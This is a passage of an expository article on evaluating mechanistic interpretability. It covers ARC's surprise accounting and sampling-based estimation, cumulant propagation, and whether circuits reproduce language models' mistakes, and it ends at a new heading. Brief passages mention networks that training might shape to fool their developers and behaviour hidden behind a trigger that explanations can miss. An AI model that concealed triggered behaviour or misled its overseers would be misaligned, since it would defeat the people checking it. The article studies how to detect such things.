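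The compact proofs by Gross and colleagues guarantee a minimum accuracy over every possible input. Hadad and colleagues instead proved that a circuit agrees with its network near certain images, whether or not the network is right. The verifier needs no account of what any component computes, so its success is not evidence that anyone understands the circuit. Error also still accumulates, because verifiers usually save time by replacing exact calculations with bounds, and they still can't handle the largest current models.

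*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the approach to pretrained transformers by proving an even narrower claim. It starts from a mechanism observed on one input, such as the attention pattern of an induction head, and bounds the attention over a limited range of changes to that input. The certificates distinguish between published findings that look equally sound on a single input. But they apply only within the chosen ranges, so they don't bound the model's average performance.

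## Estimating behaviour from the weights: surprise and sampling

ARC's alternative to proof is to estimate a network's average behaviour from its weights, without allowing for the worst case. ARC starts by assuming that quantities are unrelated unless someone points out a connection. For example, we can estimate how often 0 appears among the digits of π without a proof. With no known pattern, the best guess is one in ten, which would change if someone found a pattern.

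For the networks that pick the largest of four numbers, ARC estimated accuracy by roughly following the cubic proof but approximating the leftover errors instead of bounding them. The estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

Assuming independence can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate a small probability. ARC gives the example of a network that causes a catastrophe only when three conditions hold at once, each of which holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Finding a catastrophe by random sampling would take around 10¹⁸ inputs, while measuring each condition separately takes about three million in total. But if the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends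 on how thoroughly we search for connections between the conditions.

### Counting surprise

Surprise accounting is ARC's way of scoring such an explanation. It measures, in bits, how surprising a fact about a network remains once someone has the explanation. An event of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so one coin landing heads carries one bit and ten heads in a row carry ten. The score is

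total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The surprise of the explanation counts the coincidences it relies on, which are facts about the network that could easily have been otherwise. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the behaviour would still seem to someone who knew only those facts. The sum of the two resembles a two-part code, but it applies to one fact about the network, such as its accuracy, rather than to a whole dataset.

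ARC illustrates the method with a circuit that takes eight true-or-false inputs. An AND gate outputs "true" if both its inputs are true, an OR gate outputs "true" if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The top and bottom halves of the circuit both take the same eight inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit outputs "true" for all 256 possible combinations of inputs, and the aim is to explain why.

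1. With no explanation, each output could equally well have been "false". The total is 256 bits.
2. The final gate is an OR. This costs one bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs "true" for three-quarters of random inputs, so each output now carries only 0.415 bits of surprise. The total is 1 + 106.25 = 107.25 bits.
3. The NOT gates follow a pattern. In the first layer, the bottom half has one wherever the top half doesn't, and in later layers the two halves match. There are 15 pairs of positions to check, which adds 15 bits. The halves now tend to disagree, which raises the chance of "true" to 78.1%. The total is 16 + 91.17 = 107.17 bits.
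4. Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and the other way round. Checking the seven pairs adds seven bits. Together with the pattern of NOT gates, this means that the bottom half always gives the opposite answer to the top half. One of them must be true, so the final OR gate always outputs "true". The total is 23 + 0 = 23 bits.

The pattern of NOT gates hardly improves the score on its own, but the final explanation needs it. A program that searched for explanations one fact at a time could easily discard it.

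The score also depends on what each part of the circuit might have been instead. If the circuit could have contained any of the 16 possible two-input gates, noticing the final OR would have added four bits to the score instead of one. Researchers have to choose the alternatives before they can count surprise, just as they have to choose a language before they can measure description length.

### The bits that training supplies

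A low total doesn't show whether a better explanation exists. To judge this, ARC compares the total with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. The circuit's designer chose the top half at random, made the bottom half its exact negation, and joined them with an OR gate. A randomly assembled circuit would match this design in all 23 respects with probability 1 in 2²³, so the design took 23 bits of selection. The explanation's total is also 23 bits, so there is no reason to expect a better one.

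ARC's *AlgZoo* applies the same idea to trained networks. ARC's standard of full understanding is an estimate whose total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. Training is a search through possible weights, and a search that picks out one possibility in 2ᵏ uses k bits of optimisation.

AlgZoo is a collection of small recurrent networks and transformers, with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. The task ARC has studied most is finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The simplest network studied takes a list of two numbers, so the answer is the position of the smaller one. This network has ten weights and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 inputs.

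The model's answer depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the two numbers and a₀ and a₁ are positive. The values of a₀ and a₁ differ between six regions of the possible inputs. In four regions, knowing which of a₀ and a₁ is larger is enough to show that the answer is right. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ need to be equal, and they agree to within about one part in 2,048. Simple geometry then gives an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate.

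ARC counts 14 bits for checking the signs of the weights and the sizes of four of them, 4 bits for the comparisons in four regions, and 22 bits for the near-equality in the other two. Almost no surprise remains, so the total is about 40 bits. ARC thinks it plausible that training supplied a similar number of bits, because the near-equality probably needed optimisation.

ARC has not measured how many bits training supplied, but the number can't exceed the number of bits in the weights. At 32 bits per weight, that limit is 320 bits for this network, eight times the total surprise. An explanation with more surprise than the limit falls short. For example, the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so checking every region of a much deeper network would take far more bits than its weights contain. But an explanation below the limit may still contain much more surprise than training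 supplied.

A more direct count would require knowing what share of untrained networks perform at least as well as the trained one. If the count is about 40 bits for the ten-weight network, that share is about one in a trillion, too small to find by trying random weights. The count for the explanation isn't exact either. Swapping the network's two internal neurons gives an equally good network with some signs reversed, so at least one bit spent on signs records an arbitrary outcome rather than something training had to get right. Researchers can therefore show that some explanations fail the standard, but so far they can only argue that others probably meet it.

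### Competing with sampling

In practice, ARC mainly uses another measure, the squared error of an estimate for a given amount of compute. Sampling is the baseline to improve on. If a network's outputs have a variance of 1, averaging its outputs on N random inputs gives a mean squared error of 1/N. Ten thousand inputs give a typical error of 0.01, and reducing that to 0.001 takes a million.

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that reasoning from a network's structure can always give at least as good an estimate of its behaviour as sampling with the same compute. The structural estimate may use advice about the structure if the advice isn't much longer than the list of weights.

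ARC supports the conjecture with the example of a circuit with 100 inputs that outputs "true" 49% of the time, although a simple estimate gives 50%. Sampling would detect the difference with about 10,000 samples. If the difference arises because several parts of the circuit use the same inputs, the advice can point this out. But perhaps only ten inputs matter, and the circuit just happens to output "true" on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. With no further reason to find, the advice can only identify the ten inputs, and the estimator must try the combinations. If it has enough compute to try only half of them, it will do at most slightly better than sampling. ARC therefore conjectures only that the estimator can match sampling in general, though it expects much larger gains on networks with a lot of structure.

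The conjecture as first stated had a loophole, because the advice could contain the answer. ARC therefore requires the same advice to work for randomly chosen questions about the network. A more practical version also requires an algorithm that produces the advice during training, in about the time training takes.

The conjecture still isn't fully precise, because it requires a "mechanistic" estimator and, as one researcher at ARC writes, the organisation has no clear definition of that word. The working rule is never to assume that the untested behaviour of the network, or of any part of it, resembles its tested behaviour. An estimator may still run the network on some inputs, even randomly chosen ones, as long as it uses each result only for the input that produced it.

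### Random networks

In May 2026, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at ARC showed in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that such an estimator could beat sampling on one class of networks. They studied MLPs with random weights and Gaussian inputs, and estimated the average output of each particular network rather than an average over many networks.

Their method, cumulant propagation, tracks summary statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Cumulants of higher orders measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian, for which they are all zero. The method has four steps:

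1. Start with the inputs, which each have a variance of 1. All their other cumulants are zero.
2. Multiply by the first layer's weights. The rule for updating cumulants at this step is exact. For example, the mean of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the means.
3. Apply the activation function. Approximating the function by a series of polynomials gives a formula for the new cumulants in terms of the old ones. The algorithm keeps cumulants only up to a chosen order K.
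4. Repeat for the remaining layers, and give the final means as the estimate.

A tiny network shows where the errors come from. Two independent Gaussian inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1, pass through separate ReLUs. The outputs each have mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. The next neuron subtracts one from the other, so its input has mean 0 and variance 0.682. If that input were Gaussian, its average after another ReLU would be 0.399 × √0.682 = 0.329. The true average is 0.282, because the input isn't Gaussian and is exactly zero a quarter of the time. Including the fourth-order cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.313. In a wide network, each neuron adds up hundreds of such terms, so its input is much closer to Gaussian and the error is smaller.

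Cumulants that involve the same neuron more than once, such as its variance, don't shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues calculated these cumulants more carefully, and for odd K they also tracked one extra number from the next order. With these adjustments, the mean squared error fell in proportion to 1/nᴷ for large widths n, whereas it had otherwise stopped falling with width. For polynomial activation functions and a fixed number of layers, they proved that their fastest version takes less time than sampling by a factor proportional to n if the target error is small enough.

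The researchers tested the method on ReLU networks with widths of up to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers. To find the true averages, they ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs. At a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, sampling did better once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, not running time, and in the researchers' code a small share of the operations took up most of the time.

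The method did especially well on rare events. The researchers replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether a neuron's input exceeded 3, so that the average output became a probability. With roughly enough compute to sample 5,695 inputs, the method estimated probabilities as low as about 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. Sampling with the same compute would usually find no cases.

### Deeper networks and the estimation contest

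The method works best when a network is much wider than it is deep. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. They don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling on very deep random networks.

To find better methods, ARC started the White-Box Estimation Challenge with AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning contests. Entrants receive the weights of random ReLU networks and a compute budget, and may use any method, including sampling. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* specifies networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, four times as deep as those in the warm-up round.

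Sampling had the advantage at this depth. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best Phase 1 methods tended to be variations of sampling. *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, by the participant jamesrahenry (2026), reviews the methods entrants published. In its first version, the gain from ARC's third-order method falls from 46-fold at a depth of 4 to 1.3-fold at a depth of 32, where the method also becomes unstable.

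Methods that don't sample have improved somewhat. jamesrahenry describes one team's estimator, which compresses the fourth-order information into at most four quantities per layer. In tests on 30 networks with 32 layers, its squared error was 77% lower than that of ARC's third-order method and 48% lower than that of the full fourth-order method, which takes roughly 200 times as much compute. But its squared error was still 7.94 times that of sampling with carefully spaced inputs.

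The matching sampling principle concerns the best possible method, so these results don't refute it, but current methods are far from supporting it at this depth. For Phase 2, AIcrowd made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, partly to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. Entries closed on 17 October 2026.

### Small trained networks

The behaviour of trained networks is harder to estimate because training introduces structure that the assumption of randomness doesn't account for. ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work even for a network with one hidden layer once the final weights have been trained. The largest cumulants may then be of high order, so dropping the high-order ones could lose most of the relevant information. Wu and colleagues suggest treating the weights as a structured part selected by training plus a random part, but they have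 not yet developed this into a method.

The AlgZoo networks show how hard trained networks are to understand, even when they are very small. The largest one that ARC says it more or less fully understands has 32 weights and finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of cases they had to check, and their estimate roughly matched the one from sampling. They are less sure that their estimate meets the standard of full understanding, but they learned enough to design weights by hand that achieve 99.99% accuracy on the same task.

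The next network that ARC studied in depth has 432 weights. It reads ten numbers one at a time into 16 neurons and finds the second-largest with 95.3% accuracy. One neuron approximately stores the largest number seen before the current one (or zero if all of them were negative). Another stores how much the current number exceeds it. A third stores how far the current number falls below the largest so far. Two more approximate the result of leaving out the number at one earlier position, taking the largest of the rest, and subtracting the current number.

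Leaving out positions is useful for this task. In the list 3, 9, 7, 5, leaving out the 9 makes 7 the largest remaining number, and leaving out any other number keeps 9 as the largest. These results identify the position of the largest number and the value of the second-largest. ARC used this idea to design a network of 22 neurons with 99% accuracy.

But ARC could not turn these findings into an adequate estimate of the trained network's accuracy, so its explanation has no score on either measure. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and the researchers could not match most of the network's neurons to those in their own design. They also didn't account for the errors in their approximations, which are larger for the more complicated neurons. Sampling takes about 3,000 multiplications per input, and 10,000 inputs are enough to estimate the accuracy to within about 0.2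 percentage points. ARC would regard matching this with a mechanistic estimate as a major breakthrough, and has set doing so as a public challenge.

Estimating behaviour from the weights is much further from working for language models. In experiments described in *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025), ARC researchers estimated the probability that transformers with one to four layers would favour a particular rare token. Their best method based on the model's internals beat plain sampling but did worse than importance sampling, which chooses inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects the estimate for that choice. The method based on internals was a fairly weak test of ARC's approach, because it used only the model's last hidden layer.

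### An explanation nobody reads

The most common objection to treating an estimate as an explanation is that nobody has to understand it. ARC accepts this, and expects explanations of large networks to be written in a formal language, perhaps as long as the network itself and just as incomprehensible to a person. An algorithm would use the explanation to calculate the estimate. ARC calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability".

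At a width of 256, second-order cumulant propagation tracks 32,896 variances and covariances in every layer. The resulting estimate is accurate, but a person who read all the numbers would not learn what any neuron is for. In the 432-weight network, people can describe what several neurons do, but nobody has used those descriptions to produce an estimate. ARC's measures reward only accurate estimates. That is reasonable if the aim is to calculate the probability of a catastrophe, but less so if people need to decide how to change the network.

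A low error for a given amount of compute isn't proof of mechanistic reasoning either. *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, a contest entry, describes a machine-learning model trained on 500,000 random networks to estimate averages. Such a model can be accurate because its training data resemble the test networks, even if nobody knows how it works. ARC doesn't rely on scores alone. Under its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, it offers separate prizes for the methods that most improve its understanding, and is less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and opaque code.

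Bad advice is also more dangerous here than a bad explanation is in a compact proof. A false belief about the network can only weaken a proof's bound, whereas an estimator that assumes independence can be badly wrong in either direction. ARC doesn't require the estimator to check the advice, because some true facts have no short proof. If someone tried many random networks and kept the one with the most unusual average, an observer of the search could report this, but there might be no simple way to confirm it from the final weights alone.

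For similar reasons, ARC wants to record a network's structure during training. Cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. The researcher at ARC writes that if someone scrambled a network's weights this way, analysing the finished network could be hopeless. People outside the company that trained the network might therefore be unable to find the advice they need.

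Estimates for deployed models would also need a description of the inputs those models receive, and no formula describes everything that people type. The same researcher would learn about the inputs from samples but still analyse the network mechanistically, arguing that training may have shaped the network to fool its developers, while nothing has shaped the data that way. ARC has done little concrete work on this, and it does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem that involves finding structure and using it in an estimate. The researcher expects good small examples to help a great deal, and says continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

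## Explaining correct performance or reproducing the model's errors

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation of a network should identify the inputs on which the network fails, which a good estimate of its average loss doesn't do. An explanation could aim to account for how well the network performs on average, or to reproduce its output on each input, including its mistakes.

Explaining a network's correct performance differs from reproducing its behavior mainly when the network makes mistakes. An explained version of the network can then be wrong just as often as the original but on different inputs, and comparing averages won't reveal the difference.

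### Equal losses, different functions

A critic of causal scrubbing gave the earlier example of a network that computes sin(x) when the correct answer is always 0. The network and a scrubbed version that computes cos(x) both have a mean squared error of ½ over a full cycle, but the mean squared difference between them is 1. A program that always answered 0 would be closer to the network, with a mean squared difference of ½.

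A researcher who helped develop Redwood Research's method replied that the score has to fit the question. Someone who wants to know why the network computes sin(x) should measure its distance from sin(x). Measuring its distance from 0 amounts to asking why the network does as badly as it does, and cos(x) does equally badly by that measure.

The critic answered that a researcher studying an unfamiliar network doesn't know in advance that it computes sin(x). The researcher can still compare the scrubbed outputs with the original ones, and this also works on unlabelled data. The critic suggested favouring explanations that have both a low loss and outputs close to the network's.

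The reply was that close outputs don't guarantee a complete explanation either, although comparing outputs would let fewer false explanations through. In the earlier example of sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x), an explanation with only one positive component would match the network's outputs until someone altered the network. Disabling the negative component, for example, would double the output, and a researcher relying on the explanation would not expect that.

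### The case for ignoring noise

Redwood Research compares averages mainly to avoid having to explain noise. Shlegeris connects this with generalisation, because he might want to know why a model does well on test data so that he can predict whether it will do well on a new kind of data. Reproducing any mistakes that come from random interference inside the network wouldn't help with that prediction. Neither would reproducing the effects of a rule of thumb that sometimes changes the output but makes no difference to average performance.

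Interference can arise when one neuron serves two features. Suppose a network should output x² + y², but its only neuron computes (x + y)², which adds an interference term, 2xy. Suppose also that x and y are independent, and that each is 0 on 90% of inputs, 1 on 5% and −1 on 5%. Both are nonzero on 1% of inputs, where the squared error is 4, so the mean squared error is 0.04.

Redwood Research's approach to such a network is to explain the useful terms and offer no explanation for the interference. Scrubbing then takes the interference from a random other input. This moves the errors to the wrong inputs but preserves how often they occur:

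| Version of the network | Mean squared error | Mean squared difference from the network |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.04 | 0 |
| Interference taken from another input | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Interference left out | 0 | 0.04 |

The version with misplaced interference matches the network's average loss exactly. But it matches the network's individual outputs less closely than the version that omits interference, even though that version makes the network look perfect.

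Moving the interference to other inputs did not change the loss, which suggests that the network leaves the errors uncorrected. If another part of the network had learned to compensate for the interference, moving it would have disrupted that compensation and changed the loss.

The decision to compare averages was controversial even within the team that developed causal scrubbing. The team member who replied to the critic defended it partly by saying that people care about loss for its own sake but rarely care about the distance from a network's original outputs. The team member added that a circuit that does well on one measure and badly on all the others has probably been fitted too closely to that measure.

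### The cost of mistakes in bits

Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks to pick the largest of four numbers, and the networks' average accuracy can be used to estimate roughly how much longer an explanation becomes when it has to reproduce every mistake. The figures are illustrative because they ignore differences between the networks.

The rule "return the largest number" fits in one line of code, but a typical network breaks it on 0.08% of inputs, or about 13,400. Stating the number of mistakes takes about 24 bits. That number alone doesn't explain the network's accuracy, but a few sentences about how the attention head works and why it sometimes fails would add only a few thousand bits.

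Reproducing the outputs requires a list of the mistakes. Writing them out one by one takes the 400,000 bits in the earlier estimate, but the list can be shortened. The 13,400 failures could be chosen from the 16.8 million inputs in about 2^157,000 ways, so even an efficient list of them takes about 157,000 bits. Stating which wrong answer the network gives takes up to six more bits for each failure, or about 80,000 in all. The total of nearly 240,000 bits is roughly the size of the network itself, whose 8,320 weights take about 133,000 bits at 16 bits each and 266,000 at 32 bits each.

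The list of mistakes gets shorter if the mistakes have causes. One cause is that the attention head copies numbers below about seven unreliably, but this affects only about 2,000 inputs. Even if the network failed on all of them, they would make up only about 15% of its mistakes, and describing them in a sentence would save at most about 33,000 bits.

A cause can also make mistakes more likely without determining where they occur. For example, the head has more trouble when another number is close to the largest, as in the 6.9% of inputs that the shorter proofs set aside. If all the mistakes were among those inputs, knowing this would reduce the number of bits needed to locate them from 157,000 to about 106,000. But the network also gets nearly all of those inputs right, so the mistakes would still have to be listed unless someone found what distinguishes them.

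A mistake is structured if a short description predicts when it will happen, and random, for the purposes of an explanation, if we can record it only by listing it individually. Shlegeris's argument for ignoring mistakes applies to random ones. An error rate doesn't show which kind a network makes, and a mistake that looks random may have an undiscovered cause.

### Circuits that correct the model

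In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits reproduce language models' mistakes. They divided prompts into those the full model answers correctly and those it gets wrong, then measured how often a circuit gave the same answer as the model in each group. A correct answer from the circuit counts as a disagreement when the model is wrong.

On the Mary-and-John task, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. With everything outside the circuit mean-ablated, four circuits gave these results:

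| How researchers found the circuit | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, which removes connections one at a time | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, which ranks connections using gradients | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, which learns which connections to keep | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The circuit found by hand preserved 96% of the model's average preference for the right name. Judging by its agreement rates, it would make roughly 630 mistakes on the 100,000 prompts, only about 130 of them on prompts that the model also gets wrong. That makes it slightly more accurate than the model. This error is small when explaining average performance, but the circuit is nearly useless for explaining why GPT-2 chose the wrong name.

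The three automated methods generally did no better, although they all tried to match the model's probabilities and never used the right answers. One reason may be that KL divergence doesn't measure whether two models choose the same answer. Suppose the model gives the right name a probability of 0.49 and the wrong one 0.51. A circuit that reverses these probabilities corrects the mistake, and its KL divergence is about 0.001. A circuit that gives the wrong name a probability of 0.8 reproduces the mistake, but its divergence is about 0.3. When Geng and colleagues compared circuits of equal size from the same search method, they saw that the search had often already found a circuit that reproduced the model's answers better, but its KL divergence was a reason to reject it.

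Narrow decisions can't fully explain why circuits agree with the model's correct answers more often than with its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues compared the mistakes with correct answers chosen by similarly narrow margins. On the Mary-and-John task, the circuit found by hand still agreed with 94.9% of these correct answers and 14.8% of the mistakes. On difficult science questions, however, the gap disappeared for one circuit in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The circuit agreed with 80.0% of all the correct answers, but only 46.7% of the narrow ones and 54.9% of the mistakes.

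The rarity of mistakes doesn't fully explain the gap either. Gemma-2, a model with 2 billion parameters, wrongly answered 38% of the science questions used to find its circuit. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections still reproduced 80.3% of its correct choices and only 54.4% of its wrong ones. On the Mary-and-John task, Zhang and colleagues gave mistakes half of the total weight in an ACDC search. The circuit's agreement with the model rose from 9.3% to 37.0% on mistakes but fell from 98.7% to 91.0% on correct answers.

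One exception was an EAP-IG circuit for completing the documentation of a Python function, which reproduced 69.4% of the model's mistakes and 65.6% of its correct answers. So a circuit can reproduce both about equally well, though this was partly because the circuit missed many of the correct answers.

### Mistakes with a cause

Zhang and colleagues then searched for combinations of attention head and prompt position that the hand-made Mary-and-John circuit had left out. They rewarded additions that reproduced the model's mistakes and penalised those that disturbed correct answers. The search added 63 combinations. On 26,000 new prompts, the expanded circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's 225 mistakes, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.34% to 98.93%.

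Random additions with a similar structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also tried shifting the original circuit's scores towards the wrong name, far enough that it lost as many correct answers as the extended circuit. This reproduced only 20% of the mistakes. The improvement therefore wasn't just due to the circuit being larger or more likely to pick the wrong name.

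The extended circuit reproduced 137 more mistakes than the original, and the researchers traced many of them to the object in the sentence. In the prompt "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the right name is Sara, but GPT-2 small gives Courtney a higher probability. The original circuit contains heads that normally make the model less likely to copy the repeated name. Some of the restored heads carry information about the object (here, the bone), which changes the output of these copy-suppressing heads. When the researchers put only the changed outputs into the original circuit, it reproduced 120 of the 137 mistakes.

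The researchers also replaced the information that the added heads took from the object with information from the same sentence with a snack as the object. The circuit then gave the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated this while holding the discouraging heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. Much of the effect therefore passes through those heads. They don't know which property of the object matters.

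Through a separate route, five heads in the first layer change how the model represents the correct name, making later heads less likely to retrieve it. Restoring this change alone reproduced 35 of the mistakes.

These results count against assuming that a model's leftover mistakes are just noise. The original circuit had a nearly perfect average score under mean ablation, yet many of the mistakes it failed to reproduce had a common cause. But the case study covers only one circuit and one task, and the extended circuit still failed to reproduce a quarter of the mistakes, which could be noise or have other causes.

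*Failure by Interference* (2025) also attributes mistakes to a systematic cause, in this case faulty mechanisms that overshadow sound ones when language models close parentheses incorrectly. This interference is not random, so an explanation that included only the sound mechanisms would leave out the reason for the failures. The study also shows a limit of scores based on the right answer. The researchers couldn't look for a circuit where a model's accuracy was zero, as GPT-2 small's was on closing four parentheses. People might most want an explanation of the mistakes in those cases.

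However, a circuit can reproduce a model's mistakes without correctly explaining the model. A circuit that always chose the repeated name would reproduce every mistake on the Mary-and-John task and get every other prompt wrong. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) makes a similar point about single inputs: a circuit may match the model on one input while computing a very different function. Adding more of the true mechanism can then make the circuit's output on that input less accurate while bringing its overall function closer to the model's. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat reproducing mistakes as a necessary but not sufficient test.

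### Which target each measure adopts

Half of the measures concern averages, and the others can depend on individual outputs:

| Measure | What it compares | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered, including causal scrubbing | Average losses | Performance |
| KL divergence from the network | Probabilities on each input | Outputs |
| Interchange intervention accuracy | Answers after each swap | Outputs |
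| Description length | Depends on the data | Either |
| Compact proof | A guaranteed average with the true one | Performance |
| Mechanistic estimate | An estimated average with the true one | Performance |

An interpretation loses interchange intervention accuracy when it gives the right answer and the network gives a wrong one. For example, "return the largest number" can't match every output of a network that sometimes returns another number, even before the experimenter swaps any activations. When measuring description length, the researcher chooses what to explain. The description must include every mistake if the data are the network's outputs, but not if the only fact to explain is the network's accuracy, as in ARC's surprise accounting.

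The lower bound from a compact proof is compatible with many different sets of failures. The proof's program establishes that the network is right on particular groups of inputs and counts every other input as wrong, whether or not the network fails there. The cubic proof guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%, which leaves about 790,000 inputs without a guarantee. The networks get about 13,400 inputs wrong, so they are right on more than 98% of the inputs that the proof counts as wrong.

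Gross and colleagues point out that the guarantees for separate groups of inputs can be combined with different weights, so someone who expects certain inputs to be more common in use can calculate a new bound for that mixture. The researchers also expect that most of their proofs could easily be adapted to give upper limits on accuracy. An upper limit below 100% for a group would prove that the model gets some inputs in that group wrong, but wouldn't necessarily show which ones.

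### Two scores in one benchmark

*MIB* (2025), which introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, found that researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two goals. Some wanted to find the components that help a model do a task. Others wanted to find every component that measurably affects the model's performance on the task, including those that make it worse. The benchmark has a separate score for each goal.

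Both scores start from the same ratio. For a circuit C and a network N,

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the average preference for the right answer over the answer to a contrasting prompt, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. The ratio is 1 if the circuit's average preference is as strong as the network's, and more than 1 if it is stronger. The benchmark measures f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, and plots it against size.

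The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and lower is better. A method with f = 1 at every size would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. Suppose another method leaves out the components that lower the right answer's score, so that f is about 1.5 at nearly every size. Its CPR would be about 1.5 and its CMD about 0.5, so it would score better than the first method on CPR but worse on CMD.

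The two scores can rank methods very differently:

| Task and model | Search method | CMD (lower is better) | CPR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary-and-John, GPT-2 small | Uniform gradient sampling | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Mary-and-John, GPT-2 small | EAP-IG | 0.03 | 1.85 |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 | Ranking of connections | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 | Ranking of neurons | 0.33 | 1.87 |

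Uniform gradient sampling trains its circuits to match the model's outputs, so they have about the same average preference as the model. This gives them a good CMD and an unremarkable CPR. On the multiple-choice task, the ranking of neurons has the best CPR of any method in the benchmark paper but one of the worse CMDs.

The difference also comes partly from how the researchers built the circuits. When calculating CPR, they kept the components with the most helpful effects, and when calculating CMD, they kept those with the largest effects in either direction. The rankings don't always conflict, since one version of EAP-IG did best on average on both scores.

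In the later contest, reported in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), different teams led on the two scores. One team got the strongest CPRs by combining the results of several search methods. Another got especially good CMDs, partly by removing connections whose estimated effects were helpful on some samples of prompts and harmful on others. Arad and colleagues suggest that this may suppress components with strong but inconsistent effects. It may also make particular mistakes harder to explain, since a component that usually helps but sometimes causes a wrong answer has inconsistent effects.

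*MIB* recommends CMD for explaining the full algorithm, including when its behaviour is undesirable. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for finding harmful components. Because those components have large effects, a small circuit may include them before enough of the helpful ones, which makes f too low. The objection has some merit if the aim is to find every important component. But a circuit made up mostly of harmful components doesn't behave like the model, so the penalty is reasonable if the aim is to match the model's behaviour.

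But CMD uses a preference averaged over prompts, so it doesn't test whether a circuit reproduces individual outputs. The circuits that Zhang and colleagues found for Gemma-2 on difficult science questions had a CMD of 0.055, close to the ideal of 0. They included the circuit that reproduced 80.3% of the model's correct choices but 54.4% of its mistakes. The benchmark also concentrates on tasks that a model gets right at least 75% of the time, so it provides less evidence about tasks with the most mistakes to explain.

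### When each target matters

An account of a network's average performance may be enough to predict how well it will do on new data if its mistakes are random, but the frequency of structured mistakes can change with the data. If certain objects lead GPT-2 to choose the wrong name, it will make more mistakes on a new set of prompts that mentions those objects more often. A circuit that corrects those mistakes would not predict the increase. So even someone who cares only about generalisation has a reason to find out whether the mistakes have causes.

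Averages are also insensitive to rare failures. A failure that happens on one input in a million and raises the loss on that input by 10 adds only 0.00001 to the average loss. If the gap between the baseline loss and the network's own loss is 7, as in the earlier example of a sparse autoencoder, an explanation could leave out the failure and lose only about 0.00014% of the loss recovered.

One remedy is to change the quantity being explained. Causal scrubbing and compact proofs both work with the average of any precisely defined score. A researcher worried about a particular failure could score the network 1 when the failure occurs and 0 otherwise, then try to explain the average. This would explain how often the failure happens, but not necessarily which inputs cause it. The researcher could also restrict the dataset to inputs on which the network fails. As the dataset narrows, explaining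 the average comes closer to explaining individual outputs, and for a single input they are the same.

An explanation can meet both targets and still miss a behaviour that someone has hidden in the network. If the behaviour appears only after a trigger that is missing from the test data, a circuit that leaves it out can have the right average loss and match every output on that data. Reproducing outputs more closely would help only if the researcher tested inputs that contain the trigger, or if the explanation also had to account for parts of the network that ordinary inputs don't use.

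For ordinary mistakes, Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting a circuit's agreement with the model separately for prompts the model gets right and wrong, at several circuit sizes. They also suggest recording whether a circuit that fails to reproduce a mistake gives the right answer or makes a different mistake. A circuit that gives the right answer has probably left out whatever caused the model's mistake, while one that makes a different mistake may have introduced a problem of its own. These comparisons all use the task's labels as the right answers, so someone must decide beforehand what counts as a mistake.

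## Whether the measures can say what is correct or broken inside a network

A researcher needs a standard of correctness to sort a network's answers into right and wrong. None of the measures supplies one, so the researcher must either get a standard from elsewhere or score the explanation without one.

### Where the standard comes from

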